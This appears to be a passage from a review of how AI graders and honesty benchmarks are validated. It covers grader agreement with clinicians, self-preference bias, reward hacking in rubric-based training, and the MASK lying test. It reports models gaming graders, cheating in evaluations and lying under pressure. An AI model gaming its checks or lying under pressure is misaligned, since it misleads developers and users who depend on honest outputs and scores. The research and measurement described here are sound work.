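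Without examples marked by people, the best grader's average of sensitivity and specificity was 68.8%. Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows the grader the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them. This raised the average to 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. The model caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors (81% specificity) and accepted 176 of 203 clean ones (87% sensitivity). The kappa calculated from these counts is 0.64.

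The counts leave out the 151 of 750 summaries that annotators had labelled benign or questionable. In a second test, which treated such summaries as unfaithful, the average was 77.6% with the labelled examples and 65.2% without them. The examples helped in both tests, but a fifth of the summaries were ambiguous, and leaving them out makes a grader look better.

FaithJudge suits public rankings, where many systems summarise the same articles. A hospital could not use it directly to check summaries of patient records, because each record is new and nobody has labelled nine other summaries of it. Some of the gain may also come from several models making the same mistake about an article, so that the grader only has to recognise an error a person has already marked.

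### When raters rarely give low scores

Many studies ask people for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) did this for AI-generated podcasts in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*.

Ten annotators rated 328 conversational turns from podcasts about 30 documents, with an alpha of 0.69. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.63 on average, with little variation between academic, legal, financial, policy and medical documents. The best of the older automatic measures, which counts shared words, reached 0.43. GPT-4o's correlation still leaves about 60% of the variation in the human scores unexplained. A grader could also be too generous without lowering the correlation, because adding a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

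Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, also compared average scores. They studied a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia and had three annotators rate 100 of its answers. The annotators' faithfulness scores averaged 4.78, and those of the grader, Qwen3-32B, averaged 4.82. Yet the annotators' alpha for faithfulness was only 0.01, compared with 0.50 for whether an answer was relevant and 0.60 for whether the system had found the right articles.

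Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to a ceiling effect. They argue that nearly every answer was well grounded, so the ratings clustered near 5, and that with so little variation alpha falls to about zero even if the annotators are consistent. This is only partly right. Clustering makes alpha depend on a few low marks, but alpha would still be high if the annotators gave those marks to the same answers. Suppose two annotators each give a 4 to five of 100 answers and a 5 to the rest. Alpha is 1 if they pick the same five answers and −0.05 if they pick five different ones. An alpha of 0.01 therefore means that the annotators' rare low marks hardly coincided.

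Hussain and Nielbo are probably right that most of the encyclopedia's answers were faithful, but the labels don't reliably identify the ones that weren't. The matching averages don't identify them either, because a grader can get the average right and still mark down the wrong answers. The grader's scores correlated with the annotators' averages at 0.59, which is surprisingly high for ratings this unreliable. A single strict annotator may have given most of the low marks, with the grader agreeing with that person. A better test would include more answers with known errors.

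### Errors in the human labels

Human labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But most benchmarks collect a single label per summary, and a hurried annotator may accept a summary that is mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators do this on four widely used benchmarks.

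The benchmarks had no labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five language models judge each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is 1 only if every sentence is supported, or the mean, which is the share of supported sentences. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The human labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the models, the correlations on the HaluEval benchmark were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

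The minimum may be more fragile, since one false alarm by the model turns a good summary's score to 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that their inference still holds if the models' error rate on sentences stays below a limit that depends on the benchmark. They checked the models against 492 sentences that a person had labelled, and every model was below the limit. The least accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong about as many as 28.6% of sentences on one benchmark, where the limit was 32.2%.

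They also looked for mistakes by finding summaries that people had accepted even though all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the accepted summaries on one benchmark and 40% on another. A reviewer checked 78 of the rejected sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The sample is small, and some of the errors in HaluEval were leftover website text that an annotator might reasonably have ignored. Even so, the check is good evidence that people accept summaries with real errors.

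Such mistakes can make a better grader look worse. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 summaries but overlook an error in eight of those. A perfect grader would reject the eight and agree with people only 92% of the time, while a grader that overlooks the same errors could reach 100%. Labelling individual claims, as Chung and colleagues' clinicians did, should reduce the problem. Labelling sentences may not be enough, because Zhang and colleagues found that people had accepted some sentences that were partly unsupported.

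### Graders and clinicians

Clinicians often disagree, so a grader's agreement with them is easier to judge beside their agreement with each other. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers about medical cases, some by clinicians and some by AI. The scores are for clinical reasoning, which is harder to define than faithfulness. Three leading models then graded the answers with the same rubrics:

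| Type of case | Best grader and physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | 91% | 88% |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 68% | 67% |
| Published case conferences (NEJM) | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions about treatment | 84% | 95% |

The best grader matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but the best model varied by task. On the landmark cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68%, while GPT-5 reached 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 28%. A hospital could not have known which model to choose without physicians' scores of its own. Even a few such scores can improve a grader substantially. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on between 2 and 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement by 4 to 15 points, and it then matched or exceeded the physicians on three tasks.

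Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had less success with German hospital documents in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers. For summaries of nursing notes, most graders scored about as close to the experts' median as the experts themselves did. For summaries of clinical reports, every grader was further from the median than the experts were. Replacing the expert panel with a grader changed 57.2% of the category scores and reversed 41.7% of the choices between two discharge summaries.

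In one of their tasks, the graders looked for clinically harmful errors in letters to cancer patients. They caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. Their median agreement with the experts, measured by AC1, was about 0.84, but the grader that caught 90% had the lowest, at 0.52. It presumably raised many false alarms, which lower agreement a lot when most passages are fine. A hospital that chose its grader by agreement would have rejected the one that caught the most harmful errors.

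Results also depend on what the grader judges. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a language model rated answers to patients' questions about their eyes. On accuracy, the model agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more than a trainee did (kappa 0.79 versus 0.66). On completeness, it agreed less than the trainee did (0.44 versus 0.57). Clear categories seem to help. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.85 between its grader and physicians when both used the same four categories to rate answers to surgical patients' questions.

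Several studies have found that graders agree with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other. Pakull and colleagues cite one on fact-checking individual statements, in which agreement was 93.2% for the grader and at most 88.5% between clinicians. Such a gap doesn't mean that the grader is better than a clinician. Suppose a grader and three clinicians each judge 90% of claims correctly and make independent mistakes. Any two clinicians would agree on 82% of the claims, but the majority vote of all three would be right on about 97%. The grader would agree with that majority on 88%, so it would seem more accurate than the clinicians even though it is equally accurate. A fairer comparison would also score each clinician against the majority view of several others.

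The choice of reference label can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a grader that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority 51% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author labelled 50 responses to questions that lacked important details. The majority label mostly followed the author, whose labels were close to one clinician's. All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and comparing the graders with each other would not have revealed this.

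Graders can also match human agreement more easily when people often disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of graders agreed with the main expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. But the graders' kappas were only 0.22 to 0.44, and the second human panel rescored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the graders.

A grader that learns to match clinicians also copies their standards. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases and scored its answers with their trained grader. GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases and ranked it first for 12%. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the original rubrics reward good guesses as well as reasoning. They also note that the grader gave full marks to one borderline answer, perhaps because it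 had learned from a lenient physician's scores.

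## Experiments that change the grader, the sources or the incentive

Experiments can show what a grader's verdicts depend on, while its agreement with people can't. Researchers keep the outputs fixed, change one thing, such as the grader or the documents it reads, and see whether the score changes. If it does, part of the score measured something other than the text. A score that stays the same when true claims become false doesn't measure truth. Other experiments reward a system for high scores and check whether its answers improve.

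### The same answers under two graders

*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the small pilot from November 2026, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote 150 responses under ordinary instructions and 150 more with an added sentence telling them to use only the material. Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the same responses. The table shows how often the graders found an added, unsupported claim in the answer to a part that the material covered.

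| Answers | Haiku as grader | Sonnet as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, ordinary instructions | 25% | 56% |
| Llama, ordinary instructions | 26% | 41% |
| Haiku, told to use only the material | 2% | 17% |
| Llama, told to use only the material | 8% | 19% |

In the third row, a vendor could report that either 98% or 83% of the answers were free of added claims, depending on the grader. The choice of grader also changed how the two models compared. Under ordinary instructions, Haiku handled 54% of all parts correctly and Llama 44%, according to the Haiku grader. With the Sonnet grader, the figures were 30% and 32%, too close to tell the models apart.

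The stronger grader isn't necessarily right. The pilot's author labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22. After rereading the ten disagreements with Haiku, he judged that the grader's label was better in five and his own in three. The hardest cases were answers that made a slightly stronger claim than the source, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The two graders may partly have applied different rules about how much a faithful answer can reword its source.

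Instructions can matter as much as the model. In the pilot's earlier test, Ragas, also running on Haiku, marked down all twenty responses, while the author marked down only 15. No cut-off on Ragas's score separated the clean responses from the rest. With the pilot's own grading instructions, the same model's grades matched the author's on 19 responses, though those instructions had an advantage because he wrote them.

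### Graders and their own model family

Replacing Haiku with Sonnet as the grader raised the rate of added claims by 31 points for Haiku's answers and by 15 points for Llama's. The larger increase for Haiku's answers is consistent with Haiku grading its own answers more leniently. But both graders come from Anthropic, and Haiku and Llama write differently, so the pilot can't establish whether it did.

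Favouritism is hard to measure because a grader may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of grading panels, cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons mix favouritism with real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside graders rank the same answer. On medical questions, every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

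Graders may therefore be responding to familiar wording more than to a name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports this explanation. Ten models judged sets of story requirements selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise, and the favouritism disappeared. Graders still gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, although the labels didn't name any model, and they did so even when the labels were false.

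The size of the bias varies. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no significant favouritism towards any of three model families. There is good evidence of some self-preference, but these effects are much smaller than the differences between Haiku and Sonnet in the pilot.

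The usual remedy is to use a grader from another model family, or a panel of graders. This is sensible and can reduce the effect of one model's favouritism, but adding graders helps little if none of them has access to the evidence.

### Hiding the source or showing the wrong one

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept each grader the same and changed what it could read. In one example, a user asked what it would cost to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its documents didn't give the cost. The reply looked careful, and a grader that saw only the reply found no error in any of three attempts. But one of the documents gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The grader caught the error once it could read the documents.

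They also tested three graders on 1,100 claims with human labels. Without the source document, the graders' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was between 56.5% and 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With the document, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every grader scored higher with the document than any did without it.

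Giving a grader the wrong source can produce more false complaints than giving it no source. When the researchers showed a grader the source for a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

Even a correct reference answer can make a grader less accurate. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader a news article, and it wrongly rejected 31% of the correct sentences in summaries of that article. When they added a good human-written summary, it wrongly rejected 70%, probably because two good summaries select different facts and the grader treated anything missing from the human one as unsupported. A reference did improve the grader's verdicts on questions with a single correct answer. But a discharge summary is more like the news summary, so a hospital may make its grader less accurate by giving it a doctor's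 version along with the patient's record.

The grader found 91% of the marked errors when it had only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text, and 93% when it had the whole source. This supports the retrieval step in faithfulness scoring, as long as the search finds the right passages. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers recorded beforehand failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than the control theory they used to explain them.

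### Answers that only look well sourced

A grader can prefer an answer with citations even when they add no support. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* compared 200 answers to questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles with versions that added source titles, citation markers and similar features. The content was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Source titles alone had a strong effect, and extra length didn't explain it.

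Telling the graders to ignore citations removed their preference for cited answers, and they still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time. But they became worse at noticing smaller differences. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct but the cited one left out a step in the evidence, and two annotators agreed that the uncited answer was better in 91 of them. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 always chose the uncited answer. Under the strictest instructions, it did so 2% of the time and otherwise declared a tie, while Claude and DeepSeek fell to between 11% and 15%. Somewhat milder instructions lowered the rate less, to 71.5% for Claude and 79% for DeepSeek.

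A two-step procedure worked better. A model first rewrites both answers in a standard form that keeps the evidence but drops the citation style, and a grader then compares the rewrites. This brought the share of correct choices back to at least 96.5% for all five graders tested, but it cost more than five times as much as a single verdict. The standard form records missing support, so the model that rewrites the answers may already be doing much of the grading.

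These graders chose between two answers. A citation marker should have less influence on a faithfulness grader that has to check each claim against the source.

### False claims with matching sources

Even a grader that reads every source can only check whether each claim matches its source. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the source is wrong. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one plausible but false, and gave each claim a citation that supported it. They then replaced a growing share of the true claims with the false ones.

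The citation score from DeepResearch Bench, a test of AI research reports, stayed the same throughout, whether every claim was true or every claim was false. This is correct for a measure of faithfulness to sources, but it means the score can't be read as a measure of truth. The sample is small, but that matters little to the result because the researchers designed every source to match its claim.

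The same problem occurs without planted errors when a source goes out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, using information from December 2025, January 2025 or January 2024. A standard grader gave the current reports 50.02 for comprehensiveness and the January 2025 reports 50.04. The grader checked points such as whether the report identified the relevant law, which an outdated report can do.

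Their remedy is to let the grader look things up. A program that searched for independent evidence on each claim gave scores that closely tracked the true error rate. For the dated reports, a checklist built from fresh searches lowered the score from 79 to 45 and then to 22. This is good evidence that automated grading can test factual accuracy when independent evidence is available. But a web search may still return the same page that misled the system, and it can't show whether a particular patient takes methotrexate daily or weekly, which somebody has to check with the patient or the pharmacy.

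A grader can also mark a true answer wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models deliberately false data and told them to preserve every value. One entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, but the instruction made this an error.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that score too low. The system's exact checks stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered, and its language-model checks stopped 70% to 90%. But using the complete score, the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used for comparison,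 so the score barely separated real errors from correct answers. A vendor that tests its grader on planted errors should also publish its results on real errors.

### Acting on a grader's reports

A mistaken score does more damage when a system changes its output in response. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers after reading a grader's criticisms, then used programs to check whether the answers had improved. The graders in the table are versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader without the evidence wasn't given the instructions, the source or the arithmetic problem that the answer had to fit.

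| Feedback | Instructions followed | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Grader without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Grader with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact result from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first column, the uninformed grader's reports led the models to follow 90 instructions they had missed but break 331 they had followed. That grader saw only the response, an unusually severe handicap. In a more realistic version, it also saw the user's request but not the rules on format and length. The share of instructions followed still fell by 8 points.

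Feedback from an informed grader clearly helped in only some cases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the grader, informed feedback improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points. Uninformed feedback from Haiku made all three worse, although the small loss in arithmetic could be due to chance. A faithfulness grader with the right source can therefore improve a system's drafts, and a developer can confirm the improvement by checking the revisions with something other than that grader.

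### Why a target stops being a good measure

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. The reason is that choosing outputs for their scores also chooses them for the errors in those scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as a sum:

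score = true quality + bias + random noise

Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a summariser and keeps the one with the highest score. Their true faithfulness varies with a standard deviation of two points, the grader's errors vary by the same amount, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. On average, the winner will score about seven points above the mean, but only half of that lead will be real. In general, the real share is

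σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q² is the variance of true quality and σ_E² is the variance of the grader's errors. The more the errors vary, the less of the winner's lead is real.

The developer's summariser in this example still improves, though by less than the score suggests. Quality falls when whatever raises the score also harms the text. For example, if a grader gives credit for every extra point, the system may pad its answers. Training can produce such features without anyone intending it, because it tries many outputs and reinforces whatever scores well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in 2023, when their systems' scores from an imperfect reward model kept rising while scores from a better one eventually fell.

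Comparing the two curves distinguishes gaming from leniency. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a consistently lenient grader shifts its whole curve upwards. That shift can't explain why a better grader's scores fall while the lenient grader's rise.

### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model in this way on an automated reward and also tracked how many of 84 separate questions it answered correctly:

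| Training step | Automated reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed in the other direction. Its answers became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

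In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better grader prevents reward hacking. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that list what a good answer should contain. They compared two graders, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies judged the same answers but played no part in the training.

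With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the rubric items the grader had just begun to credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these items early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

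This second curve shows the judgment of a panel of models, not people, although the panel agreed with expert graders about as well as experts agree with each other. HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

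The graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions.

A strong grader also can't correct a bad rubric. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or other faults.

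Training on a faithfulness score alone would probably push a system the other way, towards short answers and text copied from the source. A developer would need to track completeness separately to notice this.

Better grading instructions can expose some of the gaming. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to raise their scores by declaring that their answers met the requirements. The answers examined averaged 0.83 under the original grading, but 0.42 when a language model regraded them under instructions that required supporting text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with graders that reason before giving a verdict produces better models than training with graders that answer immediately. But with enough training, even the small Llama 3.1 8B learned to write answers that fooled much stronger graders.

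Training against a grader doesn't always make answers worse. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the model trained on an automated reward in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, with the rest tied. The annotators were not experts, and an answer that looks authoritative might impress both them and a grader. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), evaluators with research experience compared 30 pairs of reports, each with one report from a grader-trained research system and one from its closest rival. They judged the trained system's factual support better in 15 pairs and worse in 7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. These comparisons show that people can share the grader's preference at the end of training, but they don't show whether a version from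 earlier in training would have been better still.

### Hidden tests

Developers can also game a grader without training a model, by searching for instructions that raise its scores. In one of Wahi's production systems, the optimiser running this search added an instruction to use certain legal terms in every explanation, because a grader favoured them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects in contracts. In another case, a software bug had labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable. The optimiser deleted correct rules on tax clauses because that improved agreement with the labels.

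Test cases that the optimiser never sees are the standard defence. They worked well on Wahi's largest set, which had 100 cases: scores rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones. Most of his other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything but a large failure. Hidden cases can also expose overfitting in the grader. One grader matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of the 15 software projects used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54.

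Hidden cases protect against memorised answers, but not against a flaw in the grader. If the grader rewards certain legal terms, using them will raise scores on both the visible and hidden cases. The parallel gains on Wahi's largest set are therefore good evidence that the new instructions carried over to new contracts, but weaker evidence that the contract reviews improved. Checking whether the reviews improved requires a different standard, such as a lawyer's count of the defects found.

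Some systems look for the answers instead. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), reported that every model it tested for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat. Wahi's defence is to include a case that no honest system could pass, such as one whose answer key marks an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. A perfect score then shows that something has gone wrong. This detects leaked answers with little effort, but it wouldn't have caught the optimiser that added legal terms.

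### Graders built into the systems they grade

In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire argues that graders can lose their value even if nobody tries to cheat. She discusses search systems and AI systems that write answers from search results. Researchers first show that a grader agrees with people on existing systems. Developers then find that a similar grader is useful inside their systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. As more developers adopt it, the ranking increasingly rewards systems for containing something like the grader, even though the grader's agreement with people was measured on systems without one.

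Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, an old method of ranking documents by keywords. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score regardless of how useful those results were to users.

She objects to measuring a system's gains with the same grader that produced them, not to using graders as components. Human assessors confirm that graders improve search results, so those gains are real. A vendor has this problem if it uses a grader to remove unsupported claims from its summaries and then reports the same grader's faithfulness score. The summaries may well be better, but the score will be close to 100% because the vendor has already deleted whatever the grader would reject, and the unsupported claims that remain are the ones the grader misses.

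Dietz thinks the usual safeguards fail for the same reason. Developers can train a system against a panel of graders as easily as against one. This is a good argument about what happens over several years of competition, but it doesn't mean that safeguards achieve nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed the gaming because it was not used in training, and their stronger grader greatly reduced the gaming. An outside grader remains useful until developers begin to optimise against it.

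Her own remedy is to collect fresh human judgments on the current systems in every round of evaluation. This also handles error rates that change from one system to the next, which no statistical correction based on old labels can fix. Collecting new judgments is slower and more expensive, and the labels lose some of their independence once developers train on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the decline in quality, but each round helped less than the one before. A hospital that wants to know whether its summaries are faithful therefore needs labels the vendor has never used for training or tuning, and new ones after each major update.

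## Experiments that separate honesty from accuracy

Researchers can test a language model's honesty by asking it a factual question neutrally, asking again in a situation that rewards a false answer, and comparing the two answers. A contradiction gives them grounds to suspect dishonesty even if they don't know the correct answer. A faithfulness grader can't make this comparison because it sees only one text and its sources.

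### How the MASK benchmark works

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a 1,500-item test on this principle. They published 1,000 items in March 2025 and kept 500 private to check whether models do better on the public ones only because they have seen them.

They define lying as stating something one believes to be false, with the intention that the listener will accept it. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and honest when its statement matches its belief.

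The test begins with a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to answer falsely without telling it to lie. For an item on the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, the prompt might cast the model as a press officer who has to show that a government's policies worked. People wrote these prompts by hand because automatically generated ones were poor and repetitive.

The researchers then ask the model for the poverty rate three times without the story. For yes-or-no questions, they add two questions about related details. They define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently under these neutral conditions. If its answers conflict, or it doesn't know, they record no belief.

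Finally, a language-model grader reads each answer and extracts the value it commits to, and an ordinary program compares the values. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. These are four possible outcomes for the poverty item, with invented answers:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
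| 18% | 18% | No | Yes |
| 18% | 11.4% | No | No |

In the third row, the model makes a sincere mistake. In the last row, it states the correct figure but still counts as lying because it contradicts its own neutral answer.

MASK records an evasion when the model doesn't commit to an answer under pressure. The honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, so evasions and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers.

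### Results for 30 models

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Lying rates among the ten in their main table ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The table below shows four of those ten and one very small model. The last column combines evasions and missing beliefs.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest answers | Lies | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |
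| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok lied more than twice as often. An accuracy test would not have shown this difference. Llama lied less mostly because it evaded more, though, since its rate of honest answers was only about seven percentage points higher than Grok's.

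Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models had more correct beliefs and contradicted them more often. The negative correlation is partly due to the scoring. Llama 3.2 1B lied least, largely because it seldom had both a consistent belief and a clear answer under pressure. Excluding items on which a model had no belief made the correlation weaker, but it remained negative. It disappeared when a model was also counted as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. The results are good evidence that scale alone did not make these models more honest, but weak evidence that it made them less honest.

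Those repeated attempts also show that one honest answer is weak evidence that a model is honest. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items in a single attempt, but on 63.0% at least once in ten attempts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%.

Telling Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, to be honest and truthful raised its honesty score by 12.2 points. The instruction contains no facts, so the falsehoods it prevented can't have come from ignorance.

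### Scores from 2026

Developers now publish MASK results for their own models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the company's open coding model a score of 44.8%, close to Qwen3-Coder (48.4%) and Llama 4 Maverick (49.8%). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored far higher, at 87.3% in the report's table and 88.3% in its text. These scores exclude items on which a model has no identifiable belief and count evasions as honest, so Meta's model lied on about 55% of the remaining items.

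The model's score rose to 55.5% when the grader could also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. That reasoning often stated the true figure or expressed doubt even when the final answer didn't. The lower score is the relevant one for a user who sees only the final answer. Instructing the model to state what it knows and to reason openly about any conflict with the request raised that score by about 12 points. Meta acknowledges that it can't tell whether the model was silently ignoring its knowledge or had never learned to notice such conflicts.

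Anthropic's models score higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card (a safety report on a new model), gives Claude Mythos Preview 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 ranks that newer model above Opus 4.6 but below Mythos Preview. The September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Anthropic called Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each its most capable model yet, so honesty under pressure does not simply improve with ability.

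These scores may not be comparable across companies, because developers run the test themselves and may score it differently. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used the public items, which any model could have encountered in training.

A high score may also mean only that the test is easy. Another Anthropic test assigns Claude the persona of a human professional, and a user tries to find out whether they are talking to a person. Mythos 5 acknowledged being an AI in 99% of the original scenarios. The rate fell to 58% in harder scenarios that Anthropic wrote later, which had firmer instructions to stay in character and indirect questions, such as a request to verify a professional licence.

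### Grader errors and omissions

MASK relies on a language-model grader, so it needs the same scrutiny as a faithfulness score. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated pipeline agreed with them on 86.4%. Under Dorner and colleagues' worst-case limit, a measured lying rate could therefore be wrong by up to 13.6 points in either direction. If the agreement rate were the same for every model, the ranking of two models would be certain only if their lying rates differed by more than 27.2 points. Among the ten models in the main table, the only pairs that far apart are Grok 2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The real errors are probably smaller and partly cancel out, but 150 examples spread over so many models are too few to confirm this.

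MASK also counts only false statements, not true information that a model withholds. This makes the test easier to score, but people can mislead each other just as effectively by leaving something out. If a patient asks whether an operation went well and the surgeon praises the nursing staff instead, MASK would classify the answer as an evasion and score it as fully honest.

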